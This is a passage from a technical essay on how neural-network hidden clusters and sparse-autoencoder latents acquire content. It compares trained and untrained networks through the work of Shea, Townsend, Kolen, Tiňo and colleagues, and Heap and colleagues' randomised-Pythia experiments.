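In Nicholas Shea's 2007 account, each cluster is a *vehicle*, the philosophers' term for something that carries content, and all activation vectors in the cluster have the same content. As Townsend describes the view, clusters in two networks share their content if the same inputs activate them, regardless of the number of hidden units or the arrangement of the other clusters. This answers Fodor and Lepore without comparing distances between clusters.

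Shea chooses clusters because they explain how a network handles new inputs. A new input may differ from everything in the training set and still produce an activation vector inside an existing cluster. The rest of the network then processes that vector like the cluster's other members, which is why the output is usually right. A single unit or activation vector would not explain this, because a unit may have no stable role and a particular vector may never occur again.

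On Shea's 2007 account, a cluster's content is the input property that it is most closely associated with and that helps the network produce the correct output. The outputs have their content first, and the hidden clusters get theirs from their role in producing those outputs. Researchers can use this account to decide which content to ascribe, but Shea did not intend it to explain what makes the ascription true.

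Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, applies two theories that try to explain why a cluster represents one thing rather than another. Every cluster correlates with many things. NETtalk's vowel cluster, for example, correlates with vowels but also with letters of certain shapes. Shea's own theory, *infotel semantics*, picks out the correlation that explains why training shaped the network to behave as it does. On this theory the cluster represents vowels, because separating vowels from consonants was a useful step towards the right sound. Fodor's theory picks out the correlation that the others depend on. It gives the same answer, because the cluster correlates with letter shapes only because it correlates with vowels.

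Training therefore both forms the clusters and determines which of their many correlations counts as their content. Before training, hidden units carry information about the input, in the sense that their activations correlate with it, but on Shea's view they represent nothing. Fodor argued that most concepts must be innate, because learning a concept means testing a hypothesis, which requires already having the concept. Shea replies that NETtalk acquired its vowel and consonant clusters through small adjustments to units that had represented nothing, so no earlier concept had to contain the new one.

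Shea's argument includes the claim that NETtalk's hidden layer had no relevant clusters before training, but he cites no test of this. If an untrained NETtalk already separated vowels from consonants to some extent, training did less to create the clusters than he supposes. Training would still be needed, since only training could make the correlation with vowels the one that explains the network's behaviour. His conclusion about content might therefore hold even if an untrained network had good clusters, but his description of how the clusters arose would be wrong.

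A practical difficulty is where a cluster ends. Diagrams in this literature tend to show round clouds with wide gaps between them. When Townsend plotted the activations of small colour networks, the points crowded into the edges and corners of the space, and some neighbouring groups had no clear gap. Feraz Azhar's alternative, from 2016, takes the boundaries from the network's output weights. A region consists of all the activation vectors that lead to the same output, and its content is the input class x for which

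p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

is largest, where p(x, y) is the probability that an input belongs to class x and lands in region y. Suppose five legal sentences and one sports sentence land in one region, and four sports sentences in the other. For the first region the formula gives 0.37 for "legal" and −0.16 for "sport", so the region means "legal" and the stray sports sentence is an error. The boundaries are exact, but any output weights draw them, including random ones. The existence of such a region is no evidence of learning, whereas a cluster at least might be.

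### Townsend's colour and face networks

Churchland and Shea disagree about whether the arrangement of clusters matters. Townsend trained 660 networks on samples from the Munsell system, a standard classification of colours by hue, lightness and saturation. Each network took as input how much light a sample reflects at different wavelengths, and learned to classify the sample by one of these three properties. The networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 25 units. One dataset had 627 samples and five hues, and the other had 1,269 samples and ten hues.

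Townsend extended Laakso and Cottrell's measure by separately correlating the distances between all activation vectors, between category prototypes, and between members of the same category. He also compared the prototypes with the Munsell system, for example by placing the hues evenly around a circle and measuring the distances between them. Each cell below gives the average correlation for the smaller dataset, then the larger one.

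| Distances compared | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors, two networks with the same task | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.81, 0.78 |
| Prototypes, two networks with the same task | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Within categories, two networks with the same task | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.81, 0.77 |
| Hidden prototypes and the Munsell system | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.97 |
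| Hidden prototypes and input prototypes | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.88, 0.80 |

Training required the networks only to tell the categories apart, not to place red closer to yellow than to green. Townsend therefore reads the match with the Munsell system as support for Churchland and for Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who hold that activation vectors represent a subject by collectively resembling its structure.

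The last row of the table weakens that reading. The prototypes of the raw inputs, which no network has processed, are already arranged much like the hidden ones. Correlations also constrain one another. If a list of distances correlates at a with a second list and at b with a third, the second and third must correlate with each other at

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

or more. For the ten hues, a is 0.97 and b is 0.81, so the raw inputs must match the Munsell circle at 0.64 or better. The minimum is at least 0.63 in five of the six groups and 0.38 in the five-hue group. A good part of the resemblance was therefore in the reflected light before any training. The true figures may be much higher than these minimums, and the experiments included no untrained networks to show what a random hidden layer would make of the same inputs.

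Comparing networks that had the same inputs but different tasks gives better evidence of learning. Over all activation vectors, the correlations between these networks were only 0.07 to 0.57, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 between networks that shared a task. Structure inherited from the input would be the same whatever the task and can't explain this difference, so the hidden layer's overall arrangement was at least partly learned. Townsend could not run the same comparison on prototypes because the tasks have different categories, so the comparison doesn't show that the match with the Munsell system was learned.

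The results for face networks are harder to reconcile with Churchland's view. Townsend trained these networks to recognise 10 people in one set of photographs and 15 in another. With 80 hidden units, different networks arranged the prototypes similarly, and the correlations between their prototype distances were 0.81 and 0.82. With 5 to 25 units, these correlations fell to 0.07 for both sets, although the networks still classified faces accurately. Laakso and Cottrell's original measure stayed high, at 0.83 and 0.74, probably because every network placed photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. That is enough to produce a high correlation however the people are arranged, so a high score on the original measure may show only that two networks have the same clusters.

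These small networks fit Shea's account well, because they had the same clusters and did the same task even though the clusters were arranged differently. Townsend still argues from the colour networks that a theory which ignores the relations between clusters misses a regular feature of how networks work. But a regular feature need not contribute to content. Townsend describes the relations between and within categories as *unexploited* content, the philosopher Robert Cummins's term for information that a system carries but doesn't use. Anyone who thinks that representation requires use can accept all of Townsend's correlations and still agree with Shea.

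The prototype measure does help with another objection to Laakso and Cottrell. Garzón pointed out in 2003 that their method requires giving both networks the same inputs, whereas people learn the same concept from different examples. Prototypes can be compared as long as the networks share some categories. When Townsend compared networks trained on five hues with networks trained on ten, using different codings of the light, the prototypes for the five shared hues correlated at 0.90.

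### Clusters with a known right answer

The clusters a network should form are known for simple formal languages but not for language models. A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. To check whether a string contains an even number of a's, it needs two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called *regular languages*. If a recurrent network has learned a regular language, its hidden vectors should fall into clusters that correspond to the automaton's states.

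Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this on 59 regular languages and 1,350 networks with an accuracy of at least 80%. They ran the same strings through each network and its automaton, so they knew the true state for every hidden vector. The clustering algorithms did not receive this information. The team then measured how mixed each cluster was. If a share p_q of a cluster's vectors belongs to state q, and the automaton has n states, the cluster's *ambiguity* is

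−Σ p_q logₙ p_q.

A cluster's ambiguity is 0 if all its vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states. With four states, a cluster split equally between two has an ambiguity of 0.5.

K-means did well only when k was at least four times the number of states. With eight times as many clusters as states, it separated the states perfectly in 58% of the networks. The average ambiguity at this setting was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. K-means may need the extra clusters because a network can encode one state in several places. When Muškardin and colleagues built networks by hand to copy an automaton, the hidden vectors formed a separate cluster for each combination of state and input symbol.

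The results of *mean shift*, which looks for peaks in the density of the points, depend heavily on its settings. The researcher chooses a *bandwidth*, the size of the neighbourhood in which the algorithm looks for a peak, and this determines the number of clusters. With the software's estimated bandwidth, mean shift found fewer clusters than there were states, so some clusters inevitably mixed states. With an eighth of that bandwidth, it got a perfect result for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but sometimes by dividing about 2,500 vectors into as many as 1,500 clusters. Muškardin and colleagues accept that this weakens the result, since a cluster of one or two vectors can hardly mix states.

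Gated recurrent units (GRUs), which control how much of the old hidden state each step keeps, produced the clearest clusters, while simple recurrent networks with unbounded activations produced the most ambiguous ones.

A linear probe given the true states separated them perfectly in 91% of the networks. The state could therefore usually be read easily from the activations, even where k-means failed to find it, so a failed clustering is weak evidence that a network lacks some distinction. A successful clustering also shows less than it seems to, because Muškardin and colleagues could tell which settings worked only by checking them against the automaton. A researcher clustering a language model's activations must choose k without such a check, and may be tempted to pick the value that gives the most sensible-looking groups.

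The study also followed three networks of different types during training. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. Training therefore brought these networks' clusters closer to the automaton's states, but the correlations don't show how well the clusters matched those states at the start.

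## Why an untrained network already has clusters and selective units

Clusters can exist before training because random weights pass on groups that are already in the input. For example, take two inputs of type A, A1 = (1, 0) and A2 = (0.9, 0.1), and two of type B, B1 = (0, 1) and B2 = (0.1, 0.9). An untrained layer has three hidden units with random weights (0.8, −0.5), (−0.3, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6), and it sets negative sums to zero. Its activations are:

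| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.42 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Unit 1 is active only for A and unit 2 only for B, so a researcher labelling the units would call them an "A detector" and a "B detector". A1 and A2 lie about 0.13 apart in activation space, while A1 and B1 lie about 1.22 apart, and k-means with k = 2 would separate the two types. But the same pairs were already 0.14 and 1.41 apart in input space, so the layer has mostly kept the arrangement of the inputs.

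### How common selective units are

Random weights often separate the two types, as they did in this example. A unit whose two weights are random draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero has a 21% chance of being active for both A inputs and neither B input, and the same chance of the reverse. In a layer of 1,000 such units, about 430 would separate the two types perfectly. Each unit sets negative sums to zero, so it is inactive for every input on one side of a line through the origin, and a random line often falls between the two types.

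Perfect selectivity becomes rarer as the number of categories grows. Suppose there are ten categories, each with its own input that is 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. A random unit is active for exactly one category if exactly one of its ten weights is positive, as in about 1% of units. But almost every unit has at least one positive weight, and its top-activating examples all come from the category with the largest weight. A researcher who read only the top examples would therefore label nearly every unit with a single category, although about 99% of the units respond to several.

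Real categories overlap and vary more than these, so the percentages don't apply to them. The face-selective units in untrained image networks may still arise in a similar way, since photographs of faces share much of their layout.

### Random weights roughly preserve distances

A mathematical result explains why groups in the input tend to survive. In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that any n points can be mapped linearly into a space of fairly few dimensions with little change to the distances between them. In a later version of the result, the map is a matrix of independent random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero, suitably scaled. If the new space has at least

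k = 8 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

dimensions, then with probability at least 1 − 1/n² every squared distance stays within a fraction ε of its original value. For 1,000 points and a tolerance of 20%, k is about 3,200. For a million points it is only twice that, and the number of dimensions in the input makes no difference.

Those figures are for preserving every distance at once, which is more than clustering needs. For a single pair of points, the typical error in the squared distance with k units is √(2/k), or about 4.5% with 1,000 units. With three units it is about 80%, so the distances in the worked example were unusually accurate.

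The result has conditions. The weights must not depend on the points, which is true before training but not after it. The map must also be linear, whereas most networks apply a non-linear step, such as setting negative sums to zero. For a wide layer of this kind with normal random weights, the average effect is known. Two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ end up, after rescaling, at a squared distance of

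2 − (2/π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

One untrained layer shrinks large distances between inputs more than small ones but keeps their order. Inputs 0.11 apart stay 0.11 apart, while the distance between inputs at right angles falls from 1.41 to 1.17, and between opposite inputs from 2 to 1.41. Further layers repeat the effect. Two inputs at right angles are 71 degrees apart after one layer and 60 degrees after two, while inputs that were already close stay about as close. Groups therefore become less distinct with depth in an untrained network of this simple type.

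### Distinctions that the input does not separate

A random layer that preserves distances can't produce clusters for categories that are mixed together in the input. The standard example is *parity*, whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The strings (0, 0) and (1, 1) are even, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) are odd. Strings of the same parity are 1.41 apart, but strings of different parity are only 1 apart. In the three-unit layer above, the two same-parity pairs are 1.20 and 1.22 apart and the four different-parity pairs are 0.58 to 1.08 apart, so clustering would group strings of different parity. Longer strings have the same problem, because changing any single digit changes the parity.

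A probe can still recover parity from this layer. Multiplying the three activations by 2.41, 2.65 and −2.31 and adding the results gives about 0 for the even strings and about 1 for the odd ones. No weighted sum of the two raw inputs can separate the even strings from the odd ones. The random layer makes parity easier to recover simply by transforming the inputs nonlinearly, although longer strings would need far more random units. An untrained network can therefore do well on a probe and badly on clustering for the same property, so each analysis needs its own baseline.

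A language model receives each token as an arbitrary number, and random embeddings place all tokens at roughly equal distances from each other. "Plaintiff" is no closer to "defendant" than to "goal", so an untrained network that uses them has no cluster of legal words. It could still have a cluster of legal texts if its layers combine the tokens in a passage, because legal texts share many words.

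Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that a concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely in language, and that this sparse pattern in the text corresponds to meaning. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way, so a random network has less structure to pass on.

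### Superposition in random layers

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that are active only a few at a time, and these directions need not form clusters. Its latents often get auto-interpretability scores in an untrained language model close to those from a trained one. Heap and colleagues consider two reasons why it might find such directions in the untrained model. The random layers may preserve superposition already in the input, or they may themselves make the activations sparser.

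The case for preservation starts with a formula for the input. Suppose each input vector is

x = Dz + noise,

where z lists the strengths of many features, nearly all of them zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The same features are active at the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. In the worked example, the weights of units 1 and 2 would turn three arrows 120 degrees apart into three arrows separated by 152, 141 and 66 degrees. The arrows are less evenly spread, but each still stands for one feature.

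This algebra leaves out the non-linear step, so Heap and colleagues also tried an example that includes it. They generated 10,000 inputs from three sparse features in two dimensions and passed them through a small random network that sets negative sums to zero. In a plot, the inputs lay along arms, one for each direction. The outputs also lay along arms, with fewer points between them. The random network seemed to have increased the sparsity as well as preserving it.

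Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and a control dataset of random noise with the same mean and spread but no features. They passed both datasets through a random network with one hidden layer, then trained separate sparse autoencoders on the network's inputs and outputs. The autoencoders trained on the inputs recovered the directions of the original features almost perfectly when they had enough latents and the right penalty on activity.

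The team did not know the true directions in the outputs, so they measured how sparse the latents could be for a given accuracy in rebuilding the vectors. Before the vectors passed through the random network, the data with features allowed much sparser latents than the noise did. Afterwards, the difference was slight. Noise has no features to preserve, so the sparsity it allowed afterwards must come from the random network. An autoencoder's success in rebuilding activations from a few latents is therefore weak evidence that those latents match features of the data. This sparsity doesn't explain good labels either, because people can only describe a latent if it responds to something consistent in the text.

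Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with GloVe vectors, a widely used set of word embeddings. These differed less from matching noise than the artificial data had. Passing either the vectors or the noise through a random network again made them easier to rebuild sparsely. But GloVe vectors come from training on text, so any structure in them was learned beforehand, as with the embeddings that carried tense in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment. Heap and colleagues also used a single random seed and a network without the attention layers that language models use to combine tokens. They find some support for both explanations and leave open which matters more in language models.

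### Recurrent networks group their states by recent input

Recurrent networks have an additional source of clusters. Each hidden state depends on the current symbol and the previous state. If the random weights are small, each step shrinks the differences left by earlier symbols, so the state depends mostly on the most recent symbols.

Suppose a network has one hidden unit and reads strings of a's and b's. At each step it halves the old state, adds 0.5 for "a" or subtracts 0.5 for "b", and applies the *logistic function* σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The last two symbols then confine the state to a narrow range, whatever came before them:

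| Last two symbols | Range of the hidden state |
|---|---|
| a, a | 0.69–0.70 |
| b, a | 0.67–0.68 |
| a, b | 0.45–0.47 |
| b, b | 0.42–0.44 |

Hierarchical clustering would divide these states first by the most recent symbol and then by the one before it. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4 and the recurrent weight is 0.5, so each step shrinks the difference made by an earlier symbol to at most an eighth of its size.

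Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved the general version. Suppose that every symbol multiplies the distance between any two states by at most C, where C is less than 1. If two sequences end in the same r symbols, a network with N logistic units ends up in states at most

Cʳ √N

apart, however the sequences began. With 16 units and C = 0.5, the bound falls from 4 with no shared symbols to 0.125 with five.

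Larger networks need smaller weights to guarantee that C is below 1. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so C is below 1 whenever the recurrent weights stretch every vector by less than a factor of 4. Tiňo and colleagues used 16 units and starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5, for which the largest stretch is typically about 2.3. With the same range of weights and more than about 50 units, the largest stretch typically exceeds 4, so C is no longer guaranteed to be below 1, although the states may still group by recent symbols.

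### Reber strings in a random network

The best-known dispute over such clusters concerns an artificial grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber used in learning experiments. The grammar is a set of nodes joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, and a path from start to end spells a string such as TXS or PTVV. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next letter. A network with three hidden units accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings in one test and rejected every ungrammatical string in another. Its hidden states clustered by node, whichever letter had led there, as if the network had learned the states of the grammar.

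Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, ran all the Reber strings of up to eight letters through a random, untrained network with two hidden units. The states clustered clearly by the last two letters. Those letters almost always determine the node in the grammar (his cluster diagram has one exception, PV), so nearly every cluster also belonged to a single node. Someone could then add an output step that maps each cluster to the right node, without changing the hidden layer. Clusters also appeared in a second type of random recurrent network, in which each letter has its own recurrent weights.

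Kolen drew his weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. These weights were not especially small, but in a network with only two logistic units, weights of this size almost always shrink the distances between states at every step. He also pointed out that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' own 1988 report included a cluster diagram from before training, with states grouped by the latest letter. He concluded that the clusters most often credited to training a recurrent network are "a property independent of its training".

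That conclusion is too strong for the network with three hidden units. In Kolen's diagram, random weights put the states at node 2 in three separate places, depending on whether the last letter was T, P or X, and the states ending in T were beside a state from node 1. Each group belonged to a single node, but training merged the groups that require the same prediction, so the states at each node were together regardless of the last letter.

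Kolen's criticism applies better to larger networks. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on the same task, only two nodes had a single cluster each. The states at the other three nodes were divided by the preceding letter, although the task did not require this information. The researchers described the close match in the smaller network as the exception, since three units can hold little information beyond what prediction requires.

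They also followed the predictions of a 15-unit network during training. At first its outputs were almost the same for every letter. Later the outputs matched predictions based on the last letter alone, then on the last two, and eventually on as many as five. If random weights had left the usual trace of recent letters in the hidden states, that information was present from the start, but the network had not yet learned to use it for prediction.

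The three-unit layer at the start of this section has clusters without training, even though it is feed-forward, meaning that information passes from input to output without returning to an earlier layer. Its clusters come from the arrangement of its inputs, not the order in which it receives them. This counts against Kolen's view that cluster analysis might still be justified for feed-forward networks.

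### Predicting the next symbol from untrained clusters

Tiňo and colleagues measured how useful the clusters of an untrained recurrent network are for prediction. They ran the network on a training sequence, clustered its hidden states with k-means, and counted how often each symbol followed the states in each cluster. They then predicted the next symbol of a new sequence from the counts for the current state's cluster. This procedure, which they call a *neural prediction machine*, does not use the network's own outputs, so it works both before and after training.

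They compared these predictions with those of *Markov models*, which predict the next symbol from the last few. A fixed-order Markov model always uses the same number of symbols, while a *variable memory length* model uses more only where they improve the prediction. An untrained network with small weights resembles the variable memory length model. Sequences that share long endings produce states that lie close together, and k-means places more centres in these dense regions. The clusters there are smaller, so each stands for a longer shared ending.

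One experiment used 10,000 changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, sorted into four symbols. The other used strings such as 1243, in which every 1 in the first half is matched by a 3 in the second half and every 2 by a 4, in reverse order. A model with limited memory can't match the symbols once the strings get long enough.

The score in both experiments is the average of −log₄ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. Perfect prediction scores 0, and giving all four symbols equal probability scores 1. The network results are averages over ten runs with 16 hidden units.

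| Method | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Variable memory length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters of the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Outputs of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, training the network made little difference. The scores correspond to a geometric mean probability for the correct symbol of 0.79 with the untrained clusters and 0.82 with the trained ones. A researcher who saw only the trained network might have credited training with most of its success. The predictions from the untrained clusters did use the training sequence, because the researchers counted the next symbols in it. Like training a probe, this step did not change the hidden states.

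On the nested strings, training mattered much more, raising the typical probability from 0.39 to 0.49. Tiňo and colleagues calculated that the best possible score was about 0.48, so the trained network was close to the limit. Training helped with the long-range matching that shrinking differences make difficult. The team chose the training settings that gave the best performance, so if anything the comparison favoured the trained networks.

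The term *architectural bias*, for structure that a recurrent network has before training, comes from Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater's 1999 work on recursion in language. As Tiňo and colleagues describe it, Christiansen and Chater trained recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in increasingly complex recursive tasks. They applied *discriminant analysis*, which looks for the boundaries that best separate known classes, to the hidden states and found that some of the useful organisation existed before training. They recommended comparing networks before and after training, but did not explain the bias. Tiňo and colleagues explained it by shrinking differences between hidden states. They proposed always comparing a trained network with both a variable memory length Markov model and the clusters of the same network before training.

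Comparing a network before and after training can also show a change in what its clusters correspond to. Čerňanský, Beňušková and Makula (2007), in *Organization of the state space of a simple recurrent network*, studied networks that predicted the next word in sentences with recursive structure. The clusters corresponded to individual recent words before training and to the grammatical categories and subcategories of recent words afterwards. The networks relied on recent input both before and after training, and the finding holds only for sentences with a few levels of recursion, about as many as people can handle.

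This result makes it more plausible that Elman's network learned the difference between nouns and verbs. His method might still have found a weak version of the same split before training, because a word's average hidden vector in an untrained network contains traces of the preceding words, and nouns and verbs tend to follow different words.

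## Labels and clusters found in untrained networks: the experiments

Small worked examples show that random weights can produce selective units and clusters, but not how often the standard analyses succeed on real untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models by labelling sparse autoencoder latents. Training the models barely changed the average label scores, but it changed what the latents responded to. In an earlier study of a network for images and sounds, training clearly changed both labels and clusters.

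### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. They ran five versions of each of five model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step-0 | The original random weights | Random, but always the same for a given token |
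| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Learned |
| Noise-input control | Learned | New random noise each time the token occurs |

The autoencoders worked on the model's *residual stream*. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token has a vector that starts as its embedding. Each layer adds its result to this vector instead of replacing it. The residual stream is this vector at a given point in the network.

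Each autoencoder had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or 262,144 for the largest model. It kept the 32 most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising activity. Heap and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public text collection. They analysed every layer of the smallest models but only every fourth layer of the largest.

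Heap and colleagues then picked 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them, mainly by fuzzing, in which the model judges whether the marked words in a text fit the label. They summarised its answers as the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC), which is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. If it rates two correctly marked texts at 0.9 and 0.7 and two incorrectly marked ones at 0.8 and 0.2, the correctly marked text is rated higher in three of the four possible pairings of one with the other, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how rarely a latent is active, so a label with a high AUROC can still have low precision on ordinary text.

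### Similar label scores with and without training

At all five model sizes, the trained model and its three randomised versions scored similarly, and far above the control. Results were much the same for detection, in which the scoring model judges whole texts. In the three smallest models, scores fell towards the later layers whether or not the model had been trained. In the largest model, scores fell mainly in the trained version.

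Heap and colleagues plot most of these results as curves, but they also give exact scores for 80 latents from the largest model, with two chosen at random for each version in each of eight layers. The average AUROC in this sample is 0.85 for the trained model, 0.84 for the step-0 version, 0.87 for both re-randomised versions and 0.49 for the control. With only 16 latents per version, the differences of up to 0.03 among the first four versions could easily be due to chance, but the control's much lower score could not.

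The result held when Heap and colleagues changed the autoencoders. They trained some on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, varied the number of latents, and repeated the analysis of the smallest model with five random seeds. For the model with a billion parameters, they also trained very small autoencoders, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately, yet their labels scored about as well as before, so an autoencoder can lose much of the information in the activations and still have latents that are easy to label. Label scores did fall sharply in the later layers when an autoencoder had been trained on only a million tokens.

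The randomised models are also closer to the trained model than to the control on standard measures of how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Another common measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when the autoencoder's version of the activations replaces the originals. It can't be used for this comparison because a randomised model predicts text very badly either way, so the result is meaningful only for the trained model. It is also the only one of these measures that gives evidence about whether the model uses what the autoencoder preserves.

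### Why the noise-input control scored near chance

In the control, a word such as "plaintiff" gets a different random vector each time it occurs, so the vector doesn't identify the word. The latents still respond to something in the noise, but a label that describes words can't predict what. The labels are also very vague. One lists nouns, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions "and other parts of speech", which covers almost any text. None of the 16 control latents with exact scores exceeded 0.57.

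The control, which combined trained weights with meaningless input, scored at chance. This rules out one explanation for the randomised models' high scores, that Llama gives any label a high score. The control doesn't test for learning, because its layers are already trained. Randomised models given real text scored about as well as the fully trained model, so for this measure a consistent vector for each token matters more than anything the layers have learned.

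A latent can score near chance and still respond to something specific. All ten examples for the control's two latents in layer 28 come from the opening of a passage. Replacing the embeddings with noise keeps the tokens in order, so these latents may well respond to position. Their labels describe parts of speech and punctuation instead.

### Token entropy

Many latents of the randomised models are easy to label because they respond to a single token. In layer 24 of a re-randomised model, one latent responds to "vegetables", and its label scores 0.96. In layer 28 of another, a latent responds to the ampersand, and its label has a perfect score. Random layers add their results to the residual stream, but the token's own vector remains part of the sum, so an autoencoder can still find it late in the network.

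Heap and colleagues measured how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens. For each latent, they added up its activation on each token across its top-activating examples. If p_t is the share of the total that falls on token t, the *token entropy* is

−Σ p_t log p_t.

The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. With logarithms to base 2, a latent with 80% of its activation on "vegetables" and 20% on "fruit" has an entropy of 0.72, and a latent that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Heap and colleagues seem to use a rescaled version, because the values they give for single latents are all below 1, even for the control's widely spread latents.

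Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, stayed low throughout in the randomised models, and was always high in the control. The 80 latents with exact values show the same pattern. Each figure below is an average over eight of them.

| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
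| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Noise-input control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In this small sample, entropy completely separates the trained model's later-layer latents, where the lowest value is 0.41, from the 24 latents of the randomised models, where the highest is 0.16. The label scores for the same latents overlap and are better on average for the randomised models. Judged by label scores alone, training would seem to have made the later layers slightly less interpretable.

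Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against AUROC and found latents with both high entropy and a good label only in the trained model. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the control has it too. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse labels. Of the 80 latents, four have an entropy above 0.4 and an AUROC above 0.8, and all four come from the trained model. According to their labels, they respond to numbers used as identifiers, parts of surnames, words about death and mourning, and pieces of file paths. In the randomised models, the two highest entropies are 0.35 and 0.37, and the labels for those latents score 0.62 and 0.66.

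This is good evidence that training changed the latents as a group. It is weaker evidence about any single latent because, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge, entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is. A latent that responded to "bank" only in the financial sense would have zero entropy, even though it would depend on the surrounding words in a way that random layers are unlikely to reproduce. But a latent that responded to "tax", "Tax" and "taxes" would have fairly high entropy without being very abstract. The measure also ignores weak activations, because it uses only the top-activating examples.

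### High scores for doubtful labels

A label can also make a latent that responds to a token look as if it represents a concept. In layer 28 of the step-0 model, one latent is labelled "old" and explained as indicating age. Its score is 0.97 and its entropy is zero. Three of its five printed examples concern age, but the other two are the composer's name "Bartholdy" and the trade fair "Euromold". The latent responds to the token "old", even inside a longer word. Llama added the reference to age, and fuzzing did not penalise it because the scoring model could mark nearly every text correctly by looking for "old".

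A latent in layer 12 of a re-randomised model has a label that lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" and suggests that they stand for central or fundamental things. The words have no obvious connection and the suggested theme looks forced, but the label still scores 0.92. A label can score well on fuzzing by listing the right words, even if the words are unrelated. A stricter test would require one short description that also predicts the latent's activity on words missing from the list.

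Another label from the same model, "polite expressions of gratitude", scores 0.95, although none of the five printed examples expresses thanks. All five contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French word "parcourez". The latent may also respond to words of thanks in other texts, since many latents in the randomised models respond to two or three unrelated tokens.

Labels for the trained model are sometimes wrong in the opposite way. All five printed examples for one latent in layer 28 mention the company Procter & Gamble, which a person would notice at once. The label, which scores 0.71, instead describes "short sequences of characters" resembling fragments of words. Some of the decline in scores in the trained model's later layers may therefore come from the labeller, which handled single tokens well but missed a pattern spanning several. If so, the similar average scores understate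 the effect of training.

The trained model also has poor labels with good scores. In layer 0, one of its latents responds to "Kre" in names such as "Kregen", but its label, which scores 0.96, refers to words that start with "Re". The trained model's latents in the first layers also mostly respond to single tokens, so their labels and labelling errors resemble those of an untrained model.

### What Heap and colleagues concluded

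The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that autoencoders give only limited insight into the computations a model has learned. The later version, whose title refers instead to automated interpretability metrics, concludes more narrowly that a high average label score is not enough to show that latents reflect learned computations. It states that this result does not imply that autoencoders fail to find such computations in trained models.

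The later conclusion fits the evidence better. The entropy measure used the same autoencoders as the label scores, yet it differed between trained and untrained networks, and the difference grew with depth. That could not have happened if the autoencoders had picked up nothing that training added. The researchers have replaced the first version's broader suggestion, but it still circulates under the old title.

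The experiment covers one family of models, one text collection and one labelling model. Pythia dates from 2023, and the largest version tested is small by current standards. Korznikov and colleagues raised a related doubt in 2026 using the newer Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but they randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language models trained, so their study does not repeat this comparison.

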